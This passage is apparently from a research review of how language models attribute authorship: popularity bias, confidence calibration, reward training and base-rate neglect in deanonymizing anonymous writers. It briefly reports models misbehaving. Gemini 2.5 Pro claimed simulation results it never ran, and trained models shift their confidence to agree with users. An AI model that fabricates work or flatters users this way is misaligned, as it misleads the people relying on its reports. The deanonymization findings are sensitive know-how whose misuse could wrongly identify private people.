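Another way to test whether models favour famous answers is to keep a question the same and change how famous its wrong answers are. Abdallah, Ali and colleagues (2026) did this with factual multiple-choice questions in *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options*, using Wikipedia page views to measure popularity. In one example, the small model DeepSeek-V2-Lite chose Marguerite of Valois when the right answer was the less popular Marie de' Medici.

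For each question, the researchers had GPT-4o suggest 20 wrong answers of varying popularity, then built several versions of the question, each with a different set of three wrong answers. In the hardest version, all three were more popular than the right answer. The study's main result is that models chose popular but wrong answers 66% of the time in this version.

The design largely guarantees a number like that. When every wrong option is more popular than the right one, a model that answers wrongly always picks something more popular. The 66% matches the result for DeepSeek-V2-Lite, which got 69% of these questions wrong and also got 69% wrong when the researchers picked the wrong options at random.

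Accuracy across the versions is a fairer test, because the questions and right answers stay the same. These are the percentages of right answers on 874 questions that each require several steps of reasoning:

| Model | Wrong options picked at random | All wrong options more popular than the right one | All wrong options less popular |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 44.9 | 45.5 | 44.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.0 | 42.0 | 41.8 |
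| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 31.2 | 31.1 | 30.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 29.3 | 33.6 | 31.0 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 65.1 | 58.7 | 67.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.8 | 55.4 | 64.6 |

Popular wrong options did not lower the accuracy of the four small models, and Gemma did better with them. Abdallah and colleagues suggest that a globally famous name with no connection to the question can be easier to rule out than an obscure but plausible one. But the two larger models each scored about nine points lower when the wrong options were more popular than the right answer than when they were less popular. This is reasonable evidence of a moderate bias towards popular names in those two models, both of which date from 2025.

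Abdallah and colleagues also report that about 29% of the mistakes in the hardest version were on questions the same model answered correctly when the wrong options were unpopular. They take this as proof that the models knew the answer and were drawn away from it. But a model with the same overall accuracy in both versions must have answered just as many questions correctly only in the hardest version, so some of the switching is probably noise.

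One version is closer to the situation of a model that doesn't know the author. Its right answer was "none of the above", and its wrong options were one very popular name and two unpopular ones. Models chose "none of the above" only 11% of the time. They chose the popular name 34% of the time, which leaves an average of about 27% for each unpopular name. Models did favour the popular name, but this effect was fairly small, and their tendency to choose a name when none was right was much stronger. If they behave similarly with unsigned texts, the main problem may be that they name anyone at all, and favouring famous people may make it a little worse.

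### Who gets the credit for a quotation?

Naming the source of a quotation is more like authorship attribution, because the model sees someone's words and has no list to choose from. It depends more on memory, since the quotation may appear on many web pages with its author's name attached. Berman, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution Bias in Large Language Models*, built a test called AttriBench from quotations of five to 30 words. One part has 7,964 quotations, divided equally among Black women, Black men, white women and white men. The other has 7,656, divided equally among Asian, Black, Latino and white authors.

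The researchers matched authors across groups by the number of Google results for their names, so that each group had almost the same average count. They did this to separate the effects of race and gender from the effect of fame. The counts agreed well with how often the names appear in a large public collection of training text.

Berman and colleagues tested 11 models with step-by-step reasoning switched off or minimised. All were older than the models that Desai and colleagues asked to name human authors. GPT-5.1 did best when asked directly for the author, but it was right on only 26.7% of the quotations in the race and gender part. Accuracy rose with fame for every model, and most steeply for the best ones.

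The models sometimes answered "I don't know" even when asked directly. GPT-5.1 gave no name for about 13% of the quotations. When it named someone, it was right less than a third of the time, so it must have given a wrong name for about 60% of all the quotations.

Fame did not explain all the differences in accuracy. GPT-5.1 and Claude 4.6 Sonnet were about ten percentage points more accurate on quotations from white men than on those from any other group, although the groups were equally famous by the researchers' measure. Nine of the 11 models were at least twice as accurate on white authors as on Asian or Latino authors. To test whether these gaps arose because the web links white men's names to their words more often, the researchers searched for 3,188 of the quotations, each with its author's name. The results were similar for all four groups and slightly higher for Black women than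 for white men, yet the models were least accurate on Black women's quotations.

The groups also differed when models did not have to name anyone. Berman and colleagues asked models to summarise the context in which a quotation was written, without asking who wrote it. GPT-5.1 mentioned no author for 47% of white men's quotations and 64% of Black women's. A model can therefore favour some people over others who are equally well known, which a study of fame alone would not detect.

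These results still concern which people don't get credit for their own words. Berman and colleagues do not report whose names the models gave instead. GPT-5.1's accuracy would be the same even if it had attributed most of the quotations it got wrong to a few celebrities.

They suggest this might happen because a model that can't recall a quotation may reason that it sounds like something a certain famous author would have said, but they did not test this idea. The same mistake can also come from the training data, because people on the web often credit quotations to the wrong person. A model that repeats such an error is reproducing its training data, and any bias towards a famous name began with the people who posted the error.

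### The best-known member of the crowd

In one informal test, ChatGPT attributed Kelsey Piper's unpublished fantasy writing to K.J. Parker. This fits the usual picture of fame bias, in which models credit an established author with an unknown text. Piper's informal tests on her friends' writing produced a different kind of mistake. Mills quotes her account of those tests at length in *Anonymity Is Fine If You're Not Famous*.

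Claude Opus 4.7 attributed one friend's private chat messages to two other members of the group, one of them Piper herself. Given further passages, it named other mutual friends, and it attributed a second friend's writing to yet another friend. Piper's explanation is that people pick up habits of style from the groups they belong to.

Mills draws a more sceptical conclusion. Piper is well known within a niche, and her writing typifies its style. On this view, Claude recognises the style and names the writer who best represents it. Claude would then be right whenever Piper tested it on her own work, but it would also attribute similar writers' work to her. Her tests measured only recall, so they can't rule this out. Checking it would mean giving Claude texts by many other writers in the same niche and counting how often it answered "Kelsey Piper".

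As further support, Mills reports that Claude could not tell who wrote a recent post on Mills's own blog, even though the pasted text accidentally included the blog's title. Mills had been blogging for more than ten years and had written some short stories with hundreds of readers. A commenter, an academic with hundreds of pages of technical writing online, reported that Claude could not identify them from their travel writing, even when told their field. Like stylometry, Claude may be able to identify someone's writing in one genre but not in another.

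The friends' cases partly fit the argument. Claude did name Piper for someone else's words, and it favoured people with more writing online over the true author. But most of these wrong names belonged to people known mainly to each other, so "famous" describes them poorly. They seem to have had a similar style and, at least in some cases, enough public text for Claude to have learned it. Such a mistake could also be harder to catch than wrongly naming a celebrity, because anyone who knew the group would find it believable.

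A preference for people with a lot of public writing would also be a poor prior for a private chat. Piper publishes far more than her friend does, so she is a good guess for an unsigned article, but her larger output is very little help in telling which of them typed a message in a channel they both use.

Newer results show that correct guesses can't all come from naming a niche's best-known writer. In the Reddit test by Desai and colleagues, Fable identified about 225 accounts across 32 forums. If it had known only one leading voice in each forum, it could have identified no more than 32. Fable may still have named each forum's most prolific members in many of its wrong answers, but the researchers do not report which usernames it gave.

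## Does a model's stated confidence show when a name is right?

A plausible wrong name looks much like a right one, and asking the same question again won't expose every mistake. The model's stated confidence may be another clue. Even if it is poorly calibrated, it could still tend to be higher for right names than for wrong ones, which would at least help a user decide which names deserve attention.

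### Scoring confidence

Researchers often measure calibration with the expected calibration error (ECE). They sort the answers into groups by stated confidence, such as 0 to 10% and 10 to 20%, and find the gap in each group between the average confidence and the share of answers that are right. The ECE is the average gap, with more weight for larger groups:

ECE = sum over all groups of (share of answers in the group × |average confidence − share right|)

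Discrimination is the ability to give right answers higher confidence than wrong ones. A common measure is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. Confidence assigned at random would score 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking would score 1.

The Brier score responds to both qualities. It counts a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0:

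Brier score = average of (confidence − outcome)²

A Brier score of zero is perfect, and a model that always states 50% scores 0.25. A model gets its best expected score by stating the probability it assigns to being right, so exaggerating its confidence doesn't improve that score.

In an invented example, two models each name a writer for each of ten texts, and each get four right. Model A states 40% confidence every time. Model B states 90% for five names, four of which are right, and 50% for the other five, all wrong.

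| | ECE (lower is better) | Brier score (lower is better) | AUROC (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| Model B | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.92 |

Model A is perfectly calibrated, but its stated confidence doesn't help a user choose among its names. Model B overstates its confidence by 10 points in one group and 50 in the other, which average to an ECE of 0.30, yet a user would do much better with it. Anyone who had B's record could also correct it by reading its "90%" as 80% and its "50%" as zero, which would reduce its ECE on these texts to zero and its Brier score to 0.08. This kind of correction can't improve A, because A gives the same confidence for every answer.

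Brier scores from different tests are hard to compare. A model that names the right author 5% of the time and always states 5% confidence scores about 0.05. That looks excellent, but its confidence is as uninformative as model A's.

In a mathematical experiment, a model's stated confidence far exceeded its success rate. For *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open geometry problems that it thought it had at least an even chance of solving, with a probability for each. The researchers removed 13 unsuitable problems. For the remaining 87, the model's average stated probability was 61.7%, but it solved nine, or 10.3%. Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have received for stating 50% every time.

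The model's forecasts still ranked the problems usefully, with an AUROC of 0.71. It solved four of the 17 problems where it put its chance of success at 75% or more, and five of the other 70. With only nine successes, the quality of the ranking is uncertain. The model also made these forecasts before it tried the problems, whereas a model that names an author states its confidence after examining the text.

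### How sure the models were about authors

Desai and colleagues asked the model to list its observations about the text and weigh them before stating its confidence in each name. The table combines about 3,100 stories, papers, Reddit comments and public reviews, and leaves out the private reviews. Carbon is Gemini 4 Carbon, a newer Google model than Argon. All figures are percentages, and the fifth column is calculated from the third and fourth.

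| Model | Average confidence | Right | Answers stated at 25% or more | Share of those that were right | Wrong at 25% or more, of all answers | Wrong at 80% or more, of all answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.2 | 17.5 | 27.0 | 25.0 | 86.6 | 3 | 0.3 |
| Opus 5.5 | 14.9 | 16.9 | 18.1 | 76.2 | 4 | 0.4 |
| Sol | 13.9 | 10.9 | 16.0 | 52.2 | 8 | 1.3 |
| Carbon | 23.0 | 16.7 | 28.7 | 52.8 | 14 | 3.1 |
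| Argon | 22.3 | 14.8 | 26.7 | 52.6 | 13 | 3.3 |
| DeepSeek | 42.8 | 5.4 | 72.0 | 7.4 | 67 | 5.1 |

Fable's stated confidence distinguishes right names from wrong ones well. Out of 1,000 answers, Fable gave 250 a confidence of 25% or more, and about 217 of those were right. Only about 53 of the other 750 were right, or 7%. A user who ignored every answer below 25% would lose a fifth of the right names and about 95% of the wrong ones.

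Fable's stated confidence is too low, though, and by more than the averages suggest. Its answers above the threshold were right 87% of the time, but its stated confidence in them could have averaged at most 70%. The average over all answers was 17.5%, so even 70% would have required Fable to state 0% for every answer below the threshold. For example, when Fable correctly named the wellbeing researcher who had reviewed a paper for *Nature Sustainability*, it stated 27%, which taken at face value means the name was probably wrong.

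Argon's confidence is more useful when it is low than when it is high. By the same calculation, only about 1% of its answers below 25% were right, so a user could safely discard them. But nearly half of the answers above the threshold were wrong, and these made up 13% of all its answers. Google's newer model, Carbon, did no better.

DeepSeek stated a confidence of 25% or more for 72% of the texts, and two-thirds of all its answers were both at or above that threshold and wrong. Its confidence was slightly informative, since 7.4% of the answers at or above 25% were right, compared with under 1% of those below, but the difference is too small to be useful. Desai and colleagues could read DeepSeek's step-by-step reasoning, which was mostly hedging and indecision, but the confidence it finally stated did not reflect that hesitation.

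A model's expected calibration error is at least as large as the gap between its average confidence and its overall accuracy, however the researchers group the answers. That gap is about 0.37 for DeepSeek, 0.10 for Fable and 0.03 for Sol. Overconfident and overcautious answers can cancel out in an average, so Sol's small gap doesn't make it the most trustworthy of the three. Nearly half of the names Sol gave with at least 25% confidence were wrong.

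About one in seven of Fable's answers with a stated confidence above 25% was wrong, so a journalist or employer who acted on those names would regularly accuse the wrong person. Desai and colleagues conclude that someone could rely on the strongest model's confident answers and be right almost every time, which overstates its accuracy at this threshold.

The rate of wrong names given with at least 80% confidence is much lower, at 0.3% of all answers, or roughly ten texts. DeepSeek gave about 160 wrong names at that level and Argon about 100. But these rates are shares of all answers, including the many given with little confidence. If a model stated at least 80% confidence for only 3% of its answers, a rate of 0.3% would mean that one in ten of those names was wrong. The figures also come from one mix of texts, and the same threshold could work less well on another.

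### Confidence in what, exactly?

Underconfidence seems much greater in the test where models named AI companies. Fable recognised almost every text from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, but it stated 30% to 50% confidence for about four-fifths of them and never reached 75%. Argon, which was nearly as accurate, usually stated 85% or more.

Part of the explanation may be that the prompt asked for a company, a model family and a specific version, but only one confidence figure for the whole answer. Fable named the exact version for only about 11% of the texts in the full test. In one explanation it described the company's habits in detail, then called the version "a best guess" and gave 40% confidence. A low figure can therefore be sensible if the model was answering a different question from the one the researchers scored. The same could happen when a model guesses which person wrote a text,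 if it is sure of the research group but unsure which member was the author.

The comparison also leaves out the texts from obscure companies that Fable wrongly attributed to famous ones. With those included, its "OpenAI" answers were right only 39% of the time, so a confidence of about 40% would have been almost perfectly calibrated. The same problem arises if a tester measures confidence only on famous authors.

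### Three exam answers and six models

Lee (2026), in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, tested how sure models are about a different fact, the writer's age. Three community college students, a boy of 17, a woman of 28 and a man of 45, had answered an exam question about happiness by hand. Lee gave six models the three answers and these descriptions of the students, and asked them to match each answer to its writer and state their confidence in each match. The 17-year-old had written the most formal and hesitant answer, and the 45-year-old had written casually about ice hockey.

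Random matching would be right a third of the time. The last two columns of the table cover only the 17-year-old's answer. For the last column, Lee removed the descriptions, asked for an age, and counted an estimate as right if it was within three years of 17 or gave a range that included 17. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Matches right | Average confidence | 17-year-old matched correctly | 17-year-old's age right without options |
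|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 94 | 67 | 92 | 26 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76 | 87 | 71 | 33 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63 | 64 | 50 | 17 |
| Grok 4.5 | 35 | 73 | 19 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 25 | 86 | 19 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 23 | 88 | 10 | 0 |

The two least accurate models were among the three most confident. GPT-5.6 Sol was almost perfectly calibrated on average, but across all the matching tests its confidence had no detectable correlation with whether it was right. This makes it a real example of model A. Only Fable 5 tended to be more confident when it was right, and the correlation was weak (0.12, where 1 is perfect). The correlation was negative for Gemini, Grok and GPT-4o, so their more confident matches were wrong more often.

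Every model did worse without the options to choose from. Fable 5 had matched the 17-year-old's answer correctly 33 times out of 36, but when it had to estimate the writer's age itself, it came within three years only about a quarter of the time. Some drop was inevitable because estimating an age is harder than choosing among three descriptions, but the size of the drop suggests that the models had relied heavily on ruling out the other two people, which is possible in any closed set.

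The wording of the question also affected the stated confidence. When Lee asked DeepSeek V4 for a single confidence, it gave 88% on average. When Lee asked it to divide 100% among the three descriptions, it spread the probability so widely that its favourite can have averaged at most about 73%. That was still far too high, because the favourite was right 18% of the time.

With only three texts, the study can't show how often models misjudge writers or how well calibrated they are in general. Lee collected more than 3,000 scored answers, but they were repeated judgments of the same three texts, in one language and on one topic. Nobody gave the task to human readers for comparison.

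The confidence figures are also limited evidence because Lee chose texts whose styles ran against what readers expect from writers of those ages. Suppose adults write 88% of formal, hesitant answers. A judge who said "adult, 88% sure" would be perfectly calibrated over many such answers but wrong about this one every time the question was repeated. A test made up of such exceptions will make even a well-calibrated judge look overconfident. DeepSeek V4's results are consistent with general overconfidence, but the far larger test by Desai and colleagues is better evidence of it in DeepSeek's models.

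The study is more persuasive about differences between models, because it tested all six on the same texts. Confidence differed much more between models than between a given model's right and wrong matches.

### Where the number comes from

A language model produces text by assigning a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). When the model answers a multiple-choice question, the probability it assigns to "B" can serve as its internal confidence in B. Outsiders often can't see these probabilities in commercial models. They would also be awkward to use with names, because the model could split the probability among several ways of writing the same author's name. Researchers therefore ask the model to state its confidence as a number, which it generates like any other text.

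*Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) argues that overconfidence is unsurprising because a model learns from its training text how people express confidence, not how often the model itself is right. This can't fully explain the confidence that the best models state. Fable was right 87% of the time when its stated confidence was above 25%, and 7% of the time when it was below, so its stated confidence must reflect something related to whether it knows the author.

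In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues found that language models could assess their own answers fairly well when asked in a suitable way. The method they introduced, as described in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026), shows a model a proposed answer, asks whether the answer is true, and uses the probability the model assigns to "true". In 2023, Tian and colleagues found that chatbots' stated confidence was better calibrated than their internal probabilities, and in 2024 Xiong and colleagues reported that stated confidence was usually too high. These studies used models that are now several generations old.

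### What training does to it

Pretraining, the first stage of training, tends to make a model's internal probabilities well calibrated. The model predicts the next token in a huge collection of text, and the less probability it gave to the actual token, the larger its penalty. Suppose "yes" follows a certain phrase 70% of the time and "no" follows it 30%. With the usual logarithmic penalty, a model that gives "yes" a probability of 70% receives an average penalty of 0.88 per prediction. The average would be 1.00 at 50% and 1.10 at 90%, so training pushes the model towards 70%.

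Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) generalise this argument in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. If a simple rescaling of a model's probabilities would make them better calibrated, it would also reduce the penalty, so training should already have found it. They also prove that good calibration doesn't prevent false statements. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, a model that has only been pretrained should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong. Models may have similar trouble identifying a little-known writer whose work appears only once, though the proof doesn't cover recognising style.

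Developers then train the model to follow instructions and give answers that people or automatic checks rate highly. This training includes reinforcement learning, in which the model earns rewards for good answers. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's 2023 charts for GPT-4, which show that the model's internal probabilities closely matched its accuracy on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and matched it less closely afterwards.

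Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues measured the change in six models from Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen and Google's Gemma families, whose developers had released both versions. On multiple-choice questions, the later training raised accuracy by 3.7 percentage points on average, but it also raised the ECE by 0.13. Formatting the questions as a chat raised the ECE by another 0.03.

The researchers then showed the models possible answers and asked how likely each was to be right. The models were more confident when an answer appeared as their own earlier reply than when the same answer appeared in the user's message. The difference averaged 18 percentage points when they stated a percentage and 27 when they chose a phrase such as "very high". A user who asks a chatbot whether it is sure of a name it has just given may therefore get an inflated number. However, these models are much smaller than Fable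 or Argon, and the researchers did not ask them to name authors.

Several experiments point to the rewards as the cause. In *Know When You're Wrong*, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) compared training methods on one small Qwen model and found that learning to reproduce example answers tended to keep confidence in line with accuracy, while training for rewards made the model overconfident. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) reports the same effect from rewards for answers that a program can check, such as solutions to mathematical problems. The models in that study were already overconfident, with ECEs above 0.3, and this training made them more so.

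*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) gives the most direct evidence because it varied the reward itself. When a model was rewarded only for right answers, nothing discouraged it from stating 95% when 60% would have been accurate, and this training produced the most overconfidence. When the reward also included a Brier penalty on the stated confidence, one small Qwen model was well calibrated, and the pattern was similar in two other small models. Overconfidence therefore seems to depend on what developers reward, at least in models of that size.

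Training on people's preferences can also lead models to adjust their confidence to agree with the user, according to *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026). If someone pastes in an anonymous complaint and mentions the colleague they suspect, the model could then name that colleague and give a percentage confidence based on the user's own suspicion.

### Rewarded guesses

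Many tests of AI models also encourage guessing, because they give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two OpenAI models on a test of factual questions. The older o4-mini answered almost everything and got more than three-quarters of the questions wrong, yet scored slightly higher than GPT-5-mini, which made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer. Developers who use such scores to choose between models will favour those that guess.

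Kalai and colleagues also told four leading models of late 2025 the penalty for a wrong answer. They framed the penalty as a reward for not answering, equivalent to gaining one point for each right answer and losing either three or nine for each wrong one. A model should therefore answer only when it is more than 75% sure under the smaller penalty, or more than 90% sure under the larger. All four models would have scored higher under both penalties by answering nothing, which means that fewer than 75% of the answers they gave were right under the smaller penalty and fewer than 90% under the larger.

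This argument better explains why models give a name for almost every text than why they state the confidence they do. A model can guess freely and still report low confidence in the guess. Fable did roughly this, naming someone for most texts and reporting low confidence in most of the wrong names.

### Recent models vary widely

*ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest recent comparison of stated confidence across companies. It tested 15 models on 200 unpublished four-option questions. Some needed calculation or spatial reasoning, some asked for a particular word in a well-known book, and some were unanswerable without having been there, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. A model that guessed at random and always stated 25% confidence would have a Brier score of 0.1875.

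Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both had a Brier score of 0.103, close to the 0.105 of a single human volunteer who had internet access and a minute per question. Five of the 15 models did worse than the random guesser. The worst, Google's small Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367, and its confidence was either near 25% or above 80% on nearly all its answers. Within each company's generation, the larger model scored better, but newer models weren't always better than older ones. The researchers emphasise that the most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was not the best calibrated. That result is weak because it tied with Opus 4.6 to three decimal places, and the Brier score partly rewards accuracy anyway.

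Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four kinds of question. Fable 5 was underconfident in Lee's test, and so were Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 when they named authors. Accounts that attribute overconfidence to rewards don't explain why Anthropic's models are so often underconfident, though they are compatible with it if a company rewards caution.

The unanswerable questions come closest to a text by someone the model has never encountered. The better models sensibly stated about 25% confidence on most of them, and were right somewhat more often than that. But each question listed four options, which made the 25% chance of a correct blind guess easy to work out. A model that names an author without a list has to estimate how many people could have written the text, and for most texts the right confidence in a blind guess is close to zero.

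## Do models allow for base rates, and what happens when base rates change?

Recent models can accurately combine a base rate with other evidence if the question states all the numbers and the models reason before answering. Several older models largely ignored a stated base rate when a vivid description pointed to a different answer. A change in base rates also changes how much people can trust the names a model gives, however the model handles those rates.

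### Problems the models may have read before

The classic problems about engineers, lawyers and cabs are poor tests of a language model, because its training text probably includes them along with the right answers. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, gave models from four companies questions from the published literature on human biases. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered all ten questions about beliefs correctly, the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash five and the older Gemini 1.0 Pro two. Gemini 1.5 Pro may reason better or may just remember more, and results on well-known questions can't show which.

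In *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, Vitali and Banaji (2026) used a problem from a 2019 study of people. A man and a woman work at the same hospital, and one is a doctor and the other a nurse. GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet estimated the chance that the man was the doctor, then estimated it again after learning that one of the two had recently performed surgery. In 420 sessions each, both models gave answers close to what Bayes' rule gives from their own estimates.

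That success shows little about whether the models use base rates, though, because in at least 99% of trials they put the share of nurses who perform surgery at exactly zero. Under that assumption, Bayes' rule gives a 100% probability that a person who has performed surgery is the doctor, whatever the prior was.

Better models seem to revise their beliefs more sensibly. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) compares how far models' beliefs move on new evidence with how far they should, and finds a closer correlation in larger and more capable models. But correlation doesn't measure whether beliefs move far enough, since a model that always moved half as far as it should would still have a perfect correlation.

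### One description, two base rates

A better test follows Kahneman and Tversky's design. Li and Rui (2024), in *Dual Traits in Probabilistic Reasoning of Large Language Models*, told six models that psychologists had interviewed 100 successful professors. In one version 75 taught computer science and 25 taught humanities, and in the other the numbers were reversed. They then gave each model a description of "Jason", supposedly chosen at random, and asked it to "indicate your probability that Jason is one of the computer science professors".

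The odds a model gives for the same description should be nine times as high when the prior odds are 3 to 1 as when they are 1 to 3. The table shows the models' average answers as percentages.

| Model | Uninformative description, 75 computer scientists | Same description, 25 computer scientists | Typical computer scientist, 75 | Same description, 25 | Ratio of odds for the typical description (should be 9) |
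|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 75 | 25 | 78 | 74 | 1.25 |
| GPT-4 | 75 | 25 | 82 | 79 | 1.18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 75 | 25 | 76 | 65 | 1.68 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 71 | 27 | 89 | 76 | 2.58 |
| Mistral Large | 75 | 50 | 84 | 77 | 1.62 |
| Llama 3 70B | 75 | 25 | 88 | 83 | 1.52 |

Most of the models used the base rate perfectly when the description was uninformative, which people usually fail to do, but almost ignored it when the description fitted the stereotype of a computer scientist. GPT-4o estimated a 74% chance that the person was a computer scientist when computer scientists were the minority, and 78% when they were the majority. If the first estimate was right, the second should have been 96%. The models neglected the base rate in the same way when the description was of a typical humanities professor.

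In comparable studies of people, the odds differed by a factor of about 2 when they should have differed by a factor of 5.44. By that standard, Gemini used the base rate about as much as people do, and the other five models used it less.

Memorisation is unlikely to have made the models look better than they are here. The problem closely copies a famous one, so their training data probably included the correct reasoning, but they still didn't apply it. They may have learned the typical human mistake from the same literature.

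Li and Rui also reversed the result by changing one word in the prompt. When they told the models to "compute" the probability instead of "indicate" it, the models worked through Bayes' rule. The models evidently could apply the rule but needed a cue to do so, and a question such as "who wrote this?" doesn't contain one. However, all six models date from 2024 or earlier, and current models often reason at length without being prompted.

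### Problems no model had seen

*From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) used invented problems to rule out memorisation. The researchers generated five fictional worlds, each with eight classes of protein and six possible experiments. The model received the prior probability of every class, the rules governing each class and experiment, and the results as they came in. It then had to state the probability of each class, and they compared its answers with the exact probabilities.

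When five openly released models had to answer without reasoning first, the probability they gave the true class ended up, on average, more than 30 percentage points below that of an ideal Bayesian program that chose its own experiments. The newer models often ranked the right class first but gave it too much or too little probability, so their errors don't show consistent neglect or overuse of the prior.

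Three of the five models can reason before answering, and with reasoning switched on they came very close to the exact answers. Their remaining errors were mostly arithmetic slips. On a harder version that requires simulation, Gemini 2.5 Pro reported results from simulations it had never run. When the researchers let it run code, it wrote a suitable simulation and matched the ideal program.

The models that Desai and colleagues asked to name authors also reasoned before answering, so the better results are more relevant here. But none of those models took the protein test, which included every number they would have needed. The test also never changed the prior alone, so we can't tell from it how much weight the tested models gave the prior.

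Current models would be easy to test directly with a new set of problems. Beucler, Purcell and colleagues (2026), in *Using Large Language Models to Estimate Belief Strength in Reasoning*, published more than 100,000 short base-rate problems, such as whether a kind person from a group of 995 politicians and 5 nurses is more likely to be a politician or a nurse. They used GPT-4 and Llama 3.3 to rate how strongly each trait suggests each group, then had people solve some of the problems.

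### Base rates that nobody states

When nobody states a base rate, a model has to recall or estimate one. Li and Rui tested this with a description of "Adam" that closely fitted a graduate student in agricultural and veterinary science. They asked models how likely he was to be studying that field, business, or computer science, without saying how many students each had. Without the description, business and computer science were at least four times as likely as agricultural and veterinary science.

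The five models' answers correlated strongly with Adam's resemblance to a typical student in each field (0.90 to 0.98) and negatively with the priors (−0.88 to −0.95). People answered in much the same way about Tom W. The researchers argue that the description of Adam carried too little information to justify these answers, but they rely on the models' own estimates of how informative it was. This makes the result weaker evidence of base-rate neglect than the Jason result.

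GPT-4o also recalled the base rate inconsistently. When asked for it separately, the model estimated that 2% to 4% of students study agricultural and veterinary science, but it used figures between 10% and 30% when working through Bayes' rule for Adam. Raising a prior from 3% to 20% multiplies the odds by about eight, so a model can apply the rule correctly and still be far too confident. The same could happen with a suspected author if the resemblance that suggested a name also inflated the model's estimate of how often that person writes such texts.

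A user who asks about several suspects in separate chats may also get probabilities that can't all be right. For example, a manager who asks separately about three employees might be told that each is 50% likely to be the sole author of the same letter. Filbry and colleagues asked three models for the probabilities of related future events. When they put each question in a new conversation, the answers broke basic rules of probability in more than half of the cases for almost every model and rule. When they put all the questions in one conversation, Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers broke the rules in 10% of cases and Gemma 4 31B's in one case out of 30.

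### When fewer people can be found

Some studies of attribution vary the base rate, but they measure how this affects errors, not whether a model adjusts when told the new rate. In the AIDBench test, GPT-4-turbo's precision fell from 74% to 46% when the share of pairs with the same author fell from a half to a quarter. Bayes' rule predicts 49% for a model that keeps declaring matches exactly as before. The lower base rate can therefore account for almost the whole drop, without the model becoming any worse at comparing two articles.

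Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, studied the problem on a much larger scale. In their first test, an AI agent with web access tried to identify 338 users of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, from a summary of each person's posts. The agent therefore had much more information than a model that reads one text. The users had all linked to their own LinkedIn profiles, so the researchers knew who they were. The researchers removed names and other direct identifiers before the test.

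The agent named 226 people correctly and 25 wrongly, and it abstained on 86, which leaves one user unaccounted for. Its recall was 67% and its precision 90%. It did less well in two small tests on Reddit users:

| People tested | Right names | Wrong names | No name | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 338 Hacker News users | 226 | 25 | 86 | 90% |
| 25 academics on Reddit | 13 | 5 | 7 | 72% |
| 36 Reddit users discussing their careers | 9 | 1 | 26 | 90% |

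The researchers also tried the agent on published interviews with 33 scientists whose names had been withheld. It named 11, and the researchers judged nine of those names correct but couldn't be certain.

Every Hacker News user in the test had a public profile that the agent could in principle find. Many people who post under a pseudonym have no such profile, or have one with too little in common with their posts. If an investigator runs the agent on 1,000 people, of whom only 100 can be found, and recall among those 100 is still 67%, the agent will name about 67 of them correctly. The agent named the wrong person for 7.4% of the Hacker News users (25 of 338), and at that rate it will give 74 wrong names among the 1,000. Precision falls from 90% to about 47%, although recall and the rate of wrong names have not changed. If only ten of the 1,000 can be found, precision falls to about 8%.

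Lermen and colleagues accept that their tests may overstate recall, because people who link to their own profiles are easier to identify than most. But they argue that the rate of wrong names should carry over to real use, since they see no reason why a well-calibrated system would guess wrongly more often about an average internet user. They conclude that any name the system gives is likely to be right, whatever the setting.

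This conclusion doesn't follow. The example above uses the same wrong-name rate they found, yet more than half of the names are wrong because there are fewer right ones.

The most important assumption is how often the agent names somebody when there is no right answer to find, which the Hacker News test couldn't measure. The rate might be lower than 7.4%, because the agent may abstain when people leave few traces. It might also be higher, because there is no right candidate for the agent to choose over a wrong one. The agent gave a wrong name for 25 (22%) of the 112 Hacker News users it did not identify correctly.

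The next table repeats the example with different rates for the 900 people who can't be found. The other 100 still produce 67 right names and about seven wrong ones.

| Share of the 900 who get a wrong name | Where the rate comes from | Wrong names among all 1,000 | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.8% | Reddit users discussing their careers | 32 | 67% |
| 7.4% | All Hacker News users in the test | 74 | 47% |
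| 22% | Hacker News users not correctly identified | 208 | 24% |

The first rate is based on a single wrong name, and none of the three comes from people who truly couldn't be found. The range shows that we can infer little about a different group of people from the 90% precision in the original test.

### Larger pools and people with no match

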